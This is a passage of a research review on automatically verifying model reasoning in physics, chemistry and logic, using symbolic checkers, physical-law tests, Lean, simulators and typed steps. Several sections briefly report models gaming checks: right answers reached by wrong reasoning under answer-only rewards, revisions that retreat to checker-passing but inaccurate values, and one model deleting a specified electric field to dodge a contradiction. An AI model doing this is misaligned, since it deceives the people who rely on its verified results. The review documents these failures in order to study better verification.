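| At least one of 50 correct | 85.7% | 63.6% |

On the hardest problems, the agent picked a correct solution for six of the seven problems that had one, while choosing the most common answer worked for four. These numbers are small, and at level 4 the most common answer did better than the agent by one problem. The agent had a clearer lead with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, solving eight of the 14 level 4 problems, compared with five for the most common answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two methods tied on 20 AIME contest problems.

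It is unclear how much of the gain comes from SymPy, because the agent also reads each solution one step at a time, which the simpler judge does not. Gao and colleagues credit both differences. Solutions had 8.2 steps on average, and the agent ran a script for 83% of steps. The share checked symbolically could be lower, because a language model wrote each script and decided whether the result matched.

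The agent was good at finding concrete errors. In one cosmology problem, it recomputed the integrals for a truncated bell curve and found that the solution's average was off by a factor of σ, the width of the curve. But SymPy has no general tools for the tensor calculus of general relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory, and the agent sometimes marked down correct steps in these areas because it could not verify them.

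Gao and colleagues rate approximations as only partly verifiable. For example, the equation sin θ = θ is false in general, but SymPy can confirm that θ is the first term in the series for sin θ. Whether θ is small enough for the approximation depends on the problem. For a pendulum that swings 60° to each side, the approximation gives a period about 7% too short. SymPy would also confirm that v = √(2gh) follows from mgh = ½mv² for the ball on the ramp, even though that equation has no term for the ball's spin.

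### Testing a trace against physical laws

In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether the quantities in a trace obey the laws that apply to the problem, and use the tests to reward a model during training. The model writes its solution in pseudocode, a structured outline of the calculation, and a small language model translates it into a Python program. The program repeats the model's own calculation, so it is not an independent simulation of the physics.

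The tests come from a library of 147 law templates extracted from the reference solutions to PhysReason, a collection of physics problems. Each template contains a general law and the conditions under which it applies. For each problem, a language model selects the relevant templates and fills in the variables using the reference solution. Building the tests for 1,080 problems cost $5.35.

There are three main kinds of test. The first checks that relations such as energy conservation or the balance of forces hold, typically to within about 1%. The second checks that the quantities in the trace agree with one another. The third changes an input, reruns the program and checks that the output changes by the right amount. In one problem, a ball moves along a quarter circle of radius R in an electric field. If the checker increases R by 10% and adjusts the other inputs to match, the ball's final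 speed should rise by about 5% (a factor of √1.1).

This check could catch the error with the rolling ball, because a speed of 6.3 m/s fails an energy test that includes the ball's rotational energy. But the test would include that term only because the reference solution treats the ball as rolling. A new problem would have no reference solution, so whoever built the checker would have to decide whether the ball rolls.

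Yang and colleagues measured how reliable the tests were on traces written during training by Qwen3-VL-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The checker ran 7.3 tests per trace on average, but 19.4% of traces scored zero for technical reasons.

| Reason for a score of zero | Share of all traces |
|---|---|
| The program crashed | 11.8% |
| The checker could not match the variables | 7.0% |
| The pseudocode did not translate | 0.4% |
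| The trace contained no solving code | 0.2% |

All of these traces are closer to "unchecked" than to "fail", because the tests did not properly check their physics. Among traces that ran and had a correct answer, 89.7% passed every test, 5.4% passed some and 4.9% scored zero. Yang and colleagues put the opposite error, passing a trace with a wrong answer, at 15.8%.

They describe one example of each error. In the first, a model correctly solved a problem about a gas that is compressed, expanded and cooled in a cycle. It wrote the first law of thermodynamics as ΔU = Q + W, where W is the work done *on* the gas. The checker used ΔU = Q − W, where W is the work done *by* the gas. Both sign conventions are standard, but the mismatch made the solution fail four of its nine tests.

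In the second example, a model had to find the bandwidth of an electrical circuit with resistance R and inductance L. Its program computed the right value, but its written answer simplified the formula to R/(2L) instead of R/L. The checker tested only the program's output, so the trace passed every check. A unit check would have missed the factor-of-two error because both formulas have the same units. Comparing the written formula with the program's in SymPy would have found it.

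Yang and colleagues are most concerned about errors in how a model describes the problem. In the quarter-circle problem, one model treated a horizontal stretch of track as if it rose by R. This gave a negative value for the square of a speed, which is impossible. The model then set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction, although the problem specifies a field.

For errors like this, the researchers use a separate score. A language model lists each law the trace applies, along with the quantities it is applied to and the assumptions made. A program then compares this list with one from a reference description of the problem. The score therefore checks the idealizations and the choice of system, but only against the choices made by whoever wrote the reference.

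Qwen3-VL-8B reached 47.9% on PhysReason when the training reward covered the two scores and the answer, compared with 32.8% when it covered only the answer. Some of the gain seems to come from example solutions in the structured format, because the new method reached 37.3% without them.

### Consistency conditions in quantum field theory

Some proposals in theoretical physics have neither a proof nor an experiment to support them, so physicists rely on consistency checks. One such proposal is Seiberg duality, which holds that two theories with different particles and forces can describe the same physics at low energies. *DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) turns several of the usual checks into a program that takes two theories and looks for reasons they cannot be dual. Many of the checks use the *R-charge*, a number assigned to each field in a theory.

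| Family of conditions | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Anomalies | Certain sums over charges cancel within each theory or match between the two |
| Superpotential | Every interaction term has a total R-charge of 2 and respects the theory's symmetries |
| Central charge | A number computed from the R-charges is the same for both theories |
| Chiral ring | Lists of certain simple combinations of fields match, up to a cutoff |

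One of the anomaly conditions compares a sum of cubes. Each gaugino (a partner of a force-carrying particle) contributes 1, and each matter field with R-charge R contributes (R − 1)³. Seiberg's original example pairs a theory of quarks with a second theory that has a smaller symmetry group and extra fields called mesons. With three "colours" and five "flavours" of quark, the sums are:

| Contribution | First theory | Second theory |
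|---|---|---|
| Gauginos | 8 × 1 = 8 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Quarks | 30 × (−0.6)³ = −6.48 | 20 × (−0.4)³ = −1.28 |
| Mesons | None | 25 × (−0.2)³ = −0.20 |
| Total | 1.52 | 1.52 |

If a model left out the mesons, the second total would be 1.72 and the check would fail.

These sums do not change between high and low energies, so two theories with the same low-energy physics must have the same totals. A mismatch therefore rules out the proposed duality, but a match does not prove it, because different theories can have equal totals. For example, adding two fields with R-charges of 0.5 and 1.5 to one theory changes neither this sum nor the central charge, since (−0.5)³ and 0.5³ cancel. The chiral-ring check might detect the extra fields, but it covers only part of the ring. Yu therefore says a pass means that the program found no inconsistency in the conditions it tested.

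Each pass is still evidence for the proposal, because a wrong one could easily have failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how many wrong proposals would also pass, which Yu's benchmark doesn't measure. The benchmark consists of 145 claims that Yu broke on purpose, for example by deleting an interaction term or changing an R-charge. Yu kept only those the program rejected, so the program's error recall on this set is 100% by construction.

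Yu used the benchmark to test whether language models could repair the broken claims. DeepSeek-Chat succeeded 8% of the time with one attempt and 42% when the program could pick a passing repair from up to 11 independent attempts. Success means passing the checks, so a repaired claim could still be wrong. The program rejects exact copies of the first theory, since any theory matches itself.

For a typical valid pair, the program decides 11 of the 23 conditions in its report, a coverage of 48%, and marks the other 12 as not judged. It tests whether the R-charges it is given are consistent, but assumes they are the ones that apply at low energies.

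### What formal physics can state and prove

Lean can check units and algebra at the same time. In *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a library on the seven SI base units in which length, time, speed and force are separate types. If a statement adds a length to a time, Lean rejects it before anyone tries to prove it. The researchers also wrote 200 Lean statements of problems from university textbooks and physics competitions, half of them in mechanics.

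One problem gives an object's position as 3t² − 2t metres after t seconds and asks for its acceleration and initial velocity. In the Lean statement, the hypotheses include the formulas for motion with constant acceleration, and the conclusion is that the acceleration is 6 m/s² and the initial velocity is −2 m/s. A proof shows that these numbers follow from the hypotheses. Lean would likewise prove that the ball reaches 6.3 m/s if one of the hypotheses were mgh = ½mv².

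Li, Liu and colleagues gave each model 16 attempts per problem, with and without their library in the prompt.

| Model | Proved with the library | Proved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.5% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 14.5% | 11.5% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 specializes in mathematical proofs, but it gained little from the library. The larger general models were much better at using definitions they had just been given. But none of them proved any of the 34 hardest competition problems, while the best specialist model, Kimina-Prover, proved three.

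*PhysProver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 statements from PhysLean, a physics library. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 34.4% of them and GPT-5 proved 26.4%. A small prover proved 36.4% after training on about 5,500 physics statements.

Those results are already out of date. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used AI to formalize most of the theorems and exercises in a standard textbook on quantum computing. Its benchmark contains 1,019 statements, each with a Lean proof.

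PhysLean has since become part of Physlib, a community library that also covers quantum information. Physlib is separate from the library of Li, Liu and colleagues, which has almost the same name. In *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) report that formalizing physics has already exposed errors in published work. One was in a widely cited 2006 paper, whose stability condition for a theory with two Higgs fields missed some edge cases. They also find that AI systems are now very good at proofs but less reliable at choosing definitions.

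A bad definition can leave a theorem with no physical content. Yin and colleagues give the example of an exercise to show that an object accelerating steadily from rest travels ½at². Lean accepts a proof that defines "distance travelled" as ½at² and then shows that it equals ½at², which skips the whole exercise. A proper version would start from a position whose second derivative is a, with zero initial position and velocity, and derive the formula. *FormalScience* (2026) contains a similar case, in which a statement about the work done by an electric force lost its integral and became q(φ − 0) = qφ.

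Yin and colleagues argue that physics is more exposed to this problem than mathematics. A physics text moves between real objects and the mathematics that models them, a step that mathematical texts don't involve and that no proof assistant can check. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that Lean also can't check whether a statement's assumptions suit the physical system.

Formalization can still make the assumptions easier to examine. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest writing each approximation as a hypothesis with an explicit error bound and range of validity. For the ball to roll without slipping, the coefficient of friction must be at least 2/7 of the tangent of the ramp's angle, and a Lean statement could include this condition. Lean could then prove that the ball reaches 5.3 m/s, but someone would still have to check whether the actual ramp has enough friction.

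## Physics simulators: testing a claim by running it

A simulator can catch the mistake about the rolling ball without an energy equation that includes the ball's rotation, which the law templates of Yang and colleagues need. The user describes a solid ball on a rough ramp, and the program calculates the motion from the forces at each moment. The simulated ball reaches the bottom at 5.3 m/s, so the claim of 6.3 m/s fails. But if the description leaves out friction, the ball slides without turning and the wrong claim passes.

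Simulation can also show whether an approximation is accurate enough for the problem at hand. The small-angle formula for a pendulum's period is about 7% off when the pendulum swings 60° to each side, but only about 3% off at 40°. A checker that allows a 5% error would accept the formula at 40° and reject it at 60°.

### How a run decides a claim about a collision

Someone first has to build the scene by specifying the shapes, masses, joints and surfaces, and then set the starting positions and velocities. At each small time step, the simulator computes the forces, updates the velocities and moves the objects. A checker then reads the simulated value of the quantity in the claim and tests whether it matches the claimed value within a tolerance.

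*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem from JEE Advanced, an Indian entrance exam. A 0.10 kg mass moving at 5.00 m/s hits the middle of a 1.00 kg, 0.20 m bar that can swing on a pivot at one end. The collision loses no kinetic energy. Solving the equations for energy and angular momentum shows that the mass bounces back at 4.30 m/s and the bar turns at 6.98 radians per second.

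Suppose a reasoning trace claims a speed of 4.30 m/s and the checker allows a 5% error. Whether the claim passes depends on how the simulation is set up.

| Simulation | Speed of the mass afterwards | Verdict on 4.30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| As the problem describes, 0.1 ms steps | 4.30 m/s | Pass |
| Bar not attached to the pivot | 4.09 m/s | Fail (5.1% off) |
| Objects separate at 90% of their approach speed | 3.84 m/s | Fail |
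| 5 ms steps, first overlap 1 cm | 4.06 m/s | Fail |
| 5 ms steps, first overlap 2 cm | 5.00 m/s | Fail |

The first row and the last two assume a basic simulator that treats the contact as a stiff spring (10,000 newtons per metre). With 5 ms steps, the mass travels 2.5 cm in each step, so it may already be deep inside the bar when the program first registers a contact. The spring then pushes too hard or for too long. In the last row, the objects leave the collision with 30% more kinetic energy than they had before.

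Established simulators handle contact more carefully, but they also simplify it. MuJoCo, which two of the studies below use, relaxes the rule that rigid objects push on each other only when they touch. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that this makes the computation fast but can produce unphysical behaviour when objects slip. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) presents a rival method and reports its developers' test of MuJoCo, in which a block repeatedly sank into the ground and gained energy without a physical source. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and simulators, cites an earlier comparison which found that engines running with too large a time step "effectively simulate a different physics model".

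Prabhudesai and colleagues present a model's trace for the bar problem as an example of improved reasoning. The trace sets up both equations correctly, then gives the bar's rotation as about 5.0 radians per second and the speed as 5 − 1.33(5.0) ≈ 4.30 m/s. That subtraction should give −1.65, but the final speed is right, so the trace passes a check of its answer. The same simulation run would also give the bar's rotation, and checking that value would reveal that 5.0 is 28% too low.

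A simulator can test the final answer, here the speed, or an intermediate claim, here the rotation. Researchers also use simulators to supply observations, letting a model run experiments and read the results while it reasons. Almost all the published work uses simulators to test final answers or supply observations.

### Grading the final answer

Prabhudesai and colleagues use the simulator to write problems and grade the answers. Their system, Sim2Reason, assembles random scenes from parts such as pulleys, ramps and springs, and runs each one in MuJoCo. It then turns a value recorded during the run into a question, such as how fast block A is moving after three seconds. During training, a model gets a reward if its final answer is within 5% of the recorded value, but nothing checks the reasoning behind that answer.

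The researchers tested the trained models on 77 mechanics questions from the International Physics Olympiad. Accuracy rose from 5.7% to 13.2% for the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B, from 19.8% to 25.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 35.6% to 40.0% for the newer Qwen3-30B. On JEEBench, a set of Indian exam problems, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 34.4% to 52.3%. The olympiad gains amount to only three to six questions, but all five trained models improved.

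An answer-only reward can reward wrong reasoning. For example, a model may treat a block and the wedge it slides on as a single object and still get the right number. To find questions that allow this, the researchers removed one part of the scene or glued a joint, ran the simulation again, and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same. This eliminated about 15% of the questions. Without the filter, Qwen2.5-3B reached only 7.1% on the olympiad questions, so rewarding right answers from wrong reasoning seems to have prevented most of the gain.

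Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, also grade only the final product, but in their case it is a program. The model has to write code that solves a partial differential equation, which describes how something like temperature or water flow changes across space and time. The checker runs the code on hidden test cases and computes

reward = V · exp(−E/T₁) · exp(−D/T₂)

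V is 1 if the code runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E is the relative error of the program's solution against a reference solution. D compares how closely the two solutions satisfy the equation, and T₁ and T₂ set how strict the grading is. A program that is slightly off therefore scores higher than one that is badly off, whereas a pass-or-fail test would give both the same score.

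Before training, a seven-billion-parameter coding model solved none of the test cases on its first attempt. After training on example programs and then with this reward, it solved 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, solved 24% with no chance to debug its code. On ten types of equation not in the training data, the coding model solved 28% of cases within eight attempts after training on the example programs alone, and 57% after the full training.

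Cai and colleagues also compared a reward for V alone with one that included the error E. First-attempt success on familiar equations was 58% with V alone and 71% with both. Code that runs can still get the physics wrong, and comparing its output with a reference solution catches some of those mistakes without relying on the model's explanation of its method.

### Giving the model something to observe

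*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on 105 mechanics scenes in the MuJoCo simulator, which the models run themselves. They have 26 tools for pushing objects, advancing time and reading off quantities such as velocity. In one scene, the model has to find a friction coefficient by tilting a ramp until a block slides. *PhysMent* marks only the final answer right or wrong, with a 5% tolerance for numbers.

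The models had between 5 and 20 rounds of experiments in the simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 29.5% with 5 rounds to 66.7% with 20, but GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 40%.

Chan and colleagues also measured what share of the numerical statements in each trace came from a value the simulator had returned. They call this groundedness, though Zi and colleagues use the term differently. The share ranged from 51% for DeepSeek R1 to 74% for GLM-5, although DeepSeek R1 answered slightly more questions correctly. The measure shows only where a number came from, and a model can copy a velocity correctly and then put it in the wrong formula.

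A pass doesn't show that the model used the simulator, either. Qwen 3.5 had to measure the period of a pendulum but couldn't get it to swing. It used the textbook formula instead and made a small arithmetic error, but its answer of 2.843 seconds was still within 5% of the correct 2.837.

Some of the failures came from errors in the simulated scenes. In one, the model had to say whether a low-friction or a high-friction block would slide further after the same push. The scene file had the wrong friction values, so the high-friction block slid 4.0 m and the low-friction block 0.1 m. Kimi K2.5 wrote that this contradicted the physics, but still used the simulator's result and gave the wrong answer. In another case, the problem stated that a disk had a mass of 2 kg, but MuJoCo had computed 3.14 kg from its size and density. GPT-5.5 used the simulator's mass and got a rotational energy of 19.6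 J instead of 12.5 J. A checker using that scene would have rejected a trace with the right answer.

### Checking materials claims against references

Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, come closer to checking claims inside the reasoning. Their checker compares a model's claim with measured data, or with properties in the Materials Project database that were already computed by quantum-mechanical simulation, so it does not run a simulation itself.

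Some claims concern X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles. Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, relates the angle θ to the wavelength λ and the spacing d between layers of atoms. For silicon layers 3.14 ångströms apart and the usual copper X-ray source, the peak appears at 2θ = 28.4°. A claimed peak fails the check if it is more than 0.5° from every peak in the reference pattern. Other checks cover the size of features in microscope images, peaks in Raman spectra (which record how a material scatters laser light), stability, magnetism, and whether a material is a metal.

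Nine models passed between 55.5% and 77.4% of the checks. A human reviewer examined the flags, and the share that were real errors ranged from 77.2% for diffraction to 95.3% for stability. Most false alarms in diffraction were less than 1° from a real peak. The checker found every error that the researchers planted, but its recall on errors that models make naturally is unknown.

Kurban and colleagues then showed four of the models their violations and gave them up to two chances to revise. For comparison, they asked the models to double-check or reconsider their answers without feedback from the checker.

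| What the model received | Items | Changed from fail to pass | Changed from pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The violation | 545 | 89 | 0 |
| A request to double-check | 542 | 29 | 34 |
| A request to reconsider | 562 | 15 | 24 |

The zero is less impressive than it looks because the procedure stops as soon as a claim passes, so the model has no chance to spoil it. The main danger is that a false alarm leads the model to abandon a correct claim, and the study doesn't report how often that happened. The comparison does show that unguided revision spoiled slightly more claims than it fixed.

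The researchers also tested the final claims with tighter tolerances, such as 0.1° instead of 0.5° for diffraction. Only 29.8% of the diffraction claims and 9.9% of the Raman claims were accurate by this standard. They concluded that most of the improvement was "retreat, not correction", meaning that models moved to values that passed the checker but weren't right. This may be too harsh, since a model that moves from a nonexistent peak to within 0.3° of a real one has improved. Nobody can tell how many of the 89 changes were real corrections without knowing how accurate the same claims were before revision.

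### Testing the reason as well as the outcome

A simulation can confirm the outcome a trace predicts even if the trace gives the wrong reason for it. If a trace said that the mass left at 4.30 m/s because the bar repelled it magnetically, the simulated speed would still match.

You can test some reasons by changing the supposed cause and rerunning the simulation. Removing the pivot lowers the rebound speed from 4.30 to 4.09 m/s, which supports the claim that the pivot makes the mass bounce back faster. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) applies this idea to simulations of epidemics and supply chains. Its system, MechSim, uses language models to draw a graph of each simulator's variables and how they affect one another. An explanation of a result must follow a path through this graph. Suppose a simulator predicts that closing schools will reduce the peak of an epidemic,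 and the explanation is that children infect each other less. MechSim can change how the simulator models infection between children, rerun it, and check whether the effect on the peak changes.

Language models scored the explanations for completeness, logic, scientific soundness and faithfulness. MechSim scored best or tied for best in 31 of 36 comparisons with three other methods. There is no count of how many false explanations it caught. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used MechSim to choose COVID-19 policies, 82% of its top three choices were among those that did best in a more detailed simulator, compared with 71% for the best alternative method.

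Even a well-supported explanation of a simulation's result is only about the simulator. If the simulator assumes that everyone obeys a school closure, MechSim can trace the result to that assumption, but someone still has to find out whether people would really obey.

### How much evidence there is on intermediate claims

There is almost no direct evidence on how well simulators check reasoning steps. None of these studies both runs a simulation to test the intermediate claims in a model's trace and reports flag precision or error recall. Kurban and colleagues measure flag precision for claims about materials, but each item contains only one claim to check, and that claim is usually almost the answer itself. *World Models in Words* (2026) checks intermediate statements, such as whether an object accelerates in the direction of the net force, and its verifier can abstain. But it uses fixed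 rules and labelled data instead of simulating the scene.

One obstacle is matching words to the simulator's output, which is a long list of positions and velocities. To test "the ball bounces off the wall before it hits the table", a checker needs a program that detects bounces. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) use a language model to write such programs and an evolutionary search to improve them. The search favours programs that give similar output for similar runs and add something new to the collection. It doesn't require labelled examples of bounces, so someone still has to confirm that a program called "bounce" detects them.

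The other obstacle is building the scene. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried having models write simulator code to solve problems, but the code often failed to run or got the physics wrong. They later asked an AI agent to build scenes for three competition problems that Sim2Reason could not yet represent. The agent succeeded with one when it wrote MuJoCo files directly, and with all three, after minor corrections, when it used Sim2Reason's scene language. Once a correct scene exists, a single run can test many of the numbers in a trace, such as both the speed and the rotation in the bar problem.

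## The case for making the model write in a checkable form: types, structured steps and MolLean

Prabhudesai and colleagues' agent for building simulator scenes did better when it wrote in a language designed for the job. Some researchers would apply the same idea to reasoning traces. They think coverage is low because models write for human readers, so software has to infer which molecule "it" refers to or which earlier line a "therefore" depends on. If the model writes each step's inputs, operation and result in a fixed form, the software has much less to infer.

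Making the model write in a checkable form would prevent several of the failures described so far. Polat and colleagues' software could not read formulas with subscript characters, and Hu and colleagues' checker could not handle sentences that refer back to several earlier lines. ChemCoTBench-V2's templates already add a structured field to each explanation, and the systems in this section put most or all of the argument into such fields. Typed programming languages similarly limit what programmers can write so that the compiler can find some mistakes before the program runs.

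### What a type checker decides

A type checker tests whether each operation in a program receives the kind of value it accepts, without running the program. It rejects a program that tries to take the square root of a word, but not one that takes the square root of the wrong number.

Lean's kernel checks proofs in this way, with statements as types and proofs as programs. Logicians call this match the *Curry–Howard correspondence*, after Haskell Curry and William Howard. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, lists how it extends to compound statements, including these:

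| Statement | What a proof of it is |
|---|---|
| P and Q | A pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q |
| P or Q | A proof of one of them, with a label for which one |
| If P then Q | A function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q |
| P holds for every x | A function that takes any x and returns a proof of P for that x |

Here is a three-line argument, adapted from a logic puzzle in Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*:

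```lean
p : Courage Hattie
f : ∀ x, Courage x → Principled x
f Hattie p : Principled Hattie
```

The first line is the premise that Hattie has moral courage, and p is its proof. The second is the premise that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles. Its proof, f, is a function that takes a person and a proof that the person has moral courage.

The third line applies f to Hattie and p. The checker substitutes Hattie for x, so f's next argument must be a proof of `Courage Hattie`. Since p has that type, the result is a proof that Hattie stands up for her principles.

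The puzzle has a second character, Candy. If the model writes `f Candy p`, the checker rejects the line because f needs a proof of Candy's courage and p is about Hattie. It also rejects any attempt to use f backwards, to infer courage from standing up for one's principles. But it does not check whether the premises are true, so it accepts the argument even if Hattie is not courageous.

### Word problems as typed programs

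Perrier applies a much simpler type system to the grade-school problems in GSM8K. GPT-5 writes each solution as a small program of premises, operations and an answer, and labels each value with a unit such as "count" or "usd". Software then builds a graph of which values feed into which operations. It checks that each operation has valid inputs, that the units agree, and that a path of valid operations leads from the premises to the answer.

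A trace can pass even if some of its steps are invalid. The relaxed test requires a complete path and valid inputs for at least 30% of the steps. The strict test raises that threshold to 80%, requires consistent units in 80% of the operations, and checks that the numbers are consistent.

| Test | Traces accepted | Correct answers, accepted traces | Correct answers, rejected traces |
|---|---|---|---|
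| Relaxed | 586 of 1,200 (49%) | 87.2% | 40.9% |
| Strict | 514 of 1,200 (43%) | 91.6% | 42.4% |

If every wrong answer counts as a real error, the strict test catches 90% of the errors, and 58% of the traces it flags have wrong answers. It rejects 38% of the traces with correct answers.

The gap of almost 50 points between accepted and rejected traces may be due largely to selection. A model is more likely to produce both a tidy program and a correct answer when the question is easy, even if the type checks add nothing. Comparing accepted and rejected traces for the same question could rule this out, but Perrier does not report that comparison. For 87 of the 199 questions, no trace passed the strict test. If each question had the same number of traces, those 87 questions accounted for about three quarters of all rejected traces.

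Technical failures may also contribute. Perrier notes that GPT-5's outputs were often cut off during development, and a truncated solution usually has neither a complete path nor a correct answer. The baseline also seems faulty. GPT-5 got 19.6% of the questions right when it had to give only an answer, whereas the older GPT-4o, writing out its steps, scored 95% on GSM8K in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The reported improvement from 19.6% to 69.8% is therefore weak evidence that types help.

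The type checks also depend on correct labels. In one problem, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. GPT-5 labelled the 60 as a count instead of dollars, so the subtraction mixed units. The strict test therefore rejected the trace, though its total of $940 was right. Perrier presents this as catching an invalid operation, but a reader of the problem would find nothing wrong with subtracting $60 from $500.

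The unit rules are crude as well. They forbid division by dollars, which would rule out dividing $60 by a ticket price of $5 to find how many tickets someone can buy. They are also too permissive, because "count" covers anything countable. In a problem about a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones, a model could add the 6 clusters to the 67 raspberries and the units would match.

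### Which typed steps still need a language model

Perrier's programs contain only arithmetic. *VeryTrace* uses a language with four types of step, which can also express deductions in words.

| Step type | What it contains | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|
| COMPUTE | A calculation, such as x = 2 × 15, and the new value of x | A program recomputes it where it can |
| ASSUME | A fact or assumption from the problem | A language model compares it with the problem |
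| DEDUCE | Premises, a named rule and a claim | A language model judges whether the claim follows |
| CONCLUDE | The final answer | A language model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |

The rules for a DEDUCE step include *modus ponens* (from "if A then B" and A, infer B) and transitivity (from x = y and y = z, infer x = z). A "direct" rule covers deductions that fit none of the others. A program checks that each step cites only facts and earlier steps, which prevents circular arguments. It also tests any constraint written as a formula, such as the requirement that a robot never enter a certain square.

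The amount of work left for the language model depends on the subject. The program handled 80.7% of the checks on COMPUTE steps for AIME problems and 2.8% for CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships. For constraints, the figures were 10.8% on AIME and 0.8% on CLUTRR. A DEDUCE step makes clear what the language model has to judge, but it doesn't prove that the judgement is correct.

VeryTrace still involves translation. The solving model writes numbered steps with labelled premises and calculations, and a second model converts them into the formal language. The second model might leave out a constraint that the trace violates, which would make the trace look valid. To prevent this, a separate call first lists the facts and constraints from the problem alone.

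The mechanical checks seem to help where there is something to compute. Replacing them with a language model's judgement reduced the number of AIME problems solved from 27 to 25 out of 30, and the success rate on the largest robot-planning problems from 82% to 77%. On a set of grade-school solutions with known errors, the full checker flagged 90.3% of the faulty solutions, and 89.5% of its flags were correct. Both percentages are good, but they include the language model's verdicts as well as the program's.

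### Structured steps instead of Lean proofs

In PRoSFI, a method from Chen and colleagues, the model instead writes a formal statement of each step, and software has to find the proof. Each step must have four fields: an identifier, a list of fewer than five premises or earlier steps that the step depends on, a conclusion in formal logic, and the name of a rule. A prover then tests whether the conclusion follows from the listed items.

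The researchers used this to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, on logic puzzles like the one about Hattie. The puzzles give each premise in both English and formal logic, so the model doesn't have to translate the problem. The model received a full reward of 1 for a correct answer with every step verified, and 0.3 for a correct answer if any step failed verification.

For comparison, they trained the same model to write complete Lean proofs. It earned the full reward on only 13.77% of its responses to the hard puzzles and 4.35% of its responses to an extra, harder set. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did usually consisted of a single automatic tactic that had little to do with the model's written reasoning.

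The table compares both methods with a model trained only to get the right answer. "Sound" means the answer was correct and GPT-OSS-120B, the language model used as a judge, found no error in the reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Hard: correct | Hard: sound | Extra: correct | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, rewarded for the answer | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
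| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| Structured steps | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

On the hard puzzles, accuracy was nearly the same for all three methods, but structured steps more than tripled the share of sound reasoning compared with free text. The researchers checked 20 verdicts by hand and found the judge slightly too strict on the structured steps, so the improvement is probably real. The poor results with Lean may be due more to the model than to the approach, since the largest models now write Lean proofs of research mathematics.

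Verifying every step still doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is sound. The model first reasons in free text and then summarizes that reasoning in structured steps, and the prover checks only the summary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formal statements may not cover the whole path to the answer. The prover also tests only whether a conclusion follows, not whether the model named the right rule. In one of the outputs that Chen and colleagues read by hand, the model named the wrong one.

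### MolLean and its record of the molecule

The steps in a chemistry trace often change the molecule. The model adds a group, breaks a bond and then makes a claim about the result, and a checker has to test that claim against the right version of the molecule. *MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026) addresses this with a language in which every step refers to a molecule that the software keeps up to date. Li and Bian had both worked on the earlier study of fabricated groups in Chem-R's traces.

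The *state* is the software's current record. It contains one or more molecules, stored as graphs with numbered atoms, and a separate pool for fragments that have broken off. A *transition* is a step that changes the state, such as adding an atom, breaking a bond or attaching a group. A *readout* returns information without changing the state, and an *assertion* tests a claim, for example that the molecule has 25 carbon atoms.

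A checker written mostly in Lean processes each step. For a state S and a step a, the result is one of two things:

- accept(S′, o), where S′ is the new state and o is what the checker observed
- reject(r), where r is the reason, and the state remains S

For readouts and assertions, S′ is the same as S. Suppose the model starts with ethanol and attaches a methyl group, which gives 1-propanol. If it then asserts that the molecule has four carbons, the checker rejects the claim because there are three. The state is still 1-propanol, and the model can continue from there.

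Because a failed edit leaves the state unchanged, the atom numbers also stay valid. In one task, the model had to add a benzene ring to a molecule. It first tried to attach the ring to a carbon atom that could not form another bond, and the checker rejected the edit. The model then chose a nitrogen atom from the same numbered list, and the second edit worked.

Some changes have to happen together. In one reaction, a carbon atom loses its bond to chlorine and gains a bond to oxygen. The model's first trace formed the new bond before breaking the old one, which would have given the carbon five bonds, so the checker rejected it. The revised trace used a single operation that made both changes before the checker runs.

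The Lean code counts atoms, bonds and rings itself and uses its own patterns to identify common functional groups. For most other properties, it gets a value, called a *witness*, from an outside program such as RDKit and tests the claim against that value. In one example, the model had to raise a molecule's QED, a score for how closely it resembles known drugs. The model's edits were all valid but lowered the score from 0.674 to 0.573, so the assertion that QED had increased failed. After a revision, the score was 0.767. Lean checks only the comparison and relies on RDKit for the scores.

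A MolLean trace is *sound* if the checker accepts every declared operation and the final state meets the closing conditions, such as a balanced charge. A sound trace may still not do what the user wanted. If the user asks the model to raise QED but the model declares that it will lower it, a trace that lowers QED is still sound.

### Results on 12 chemistry tasks

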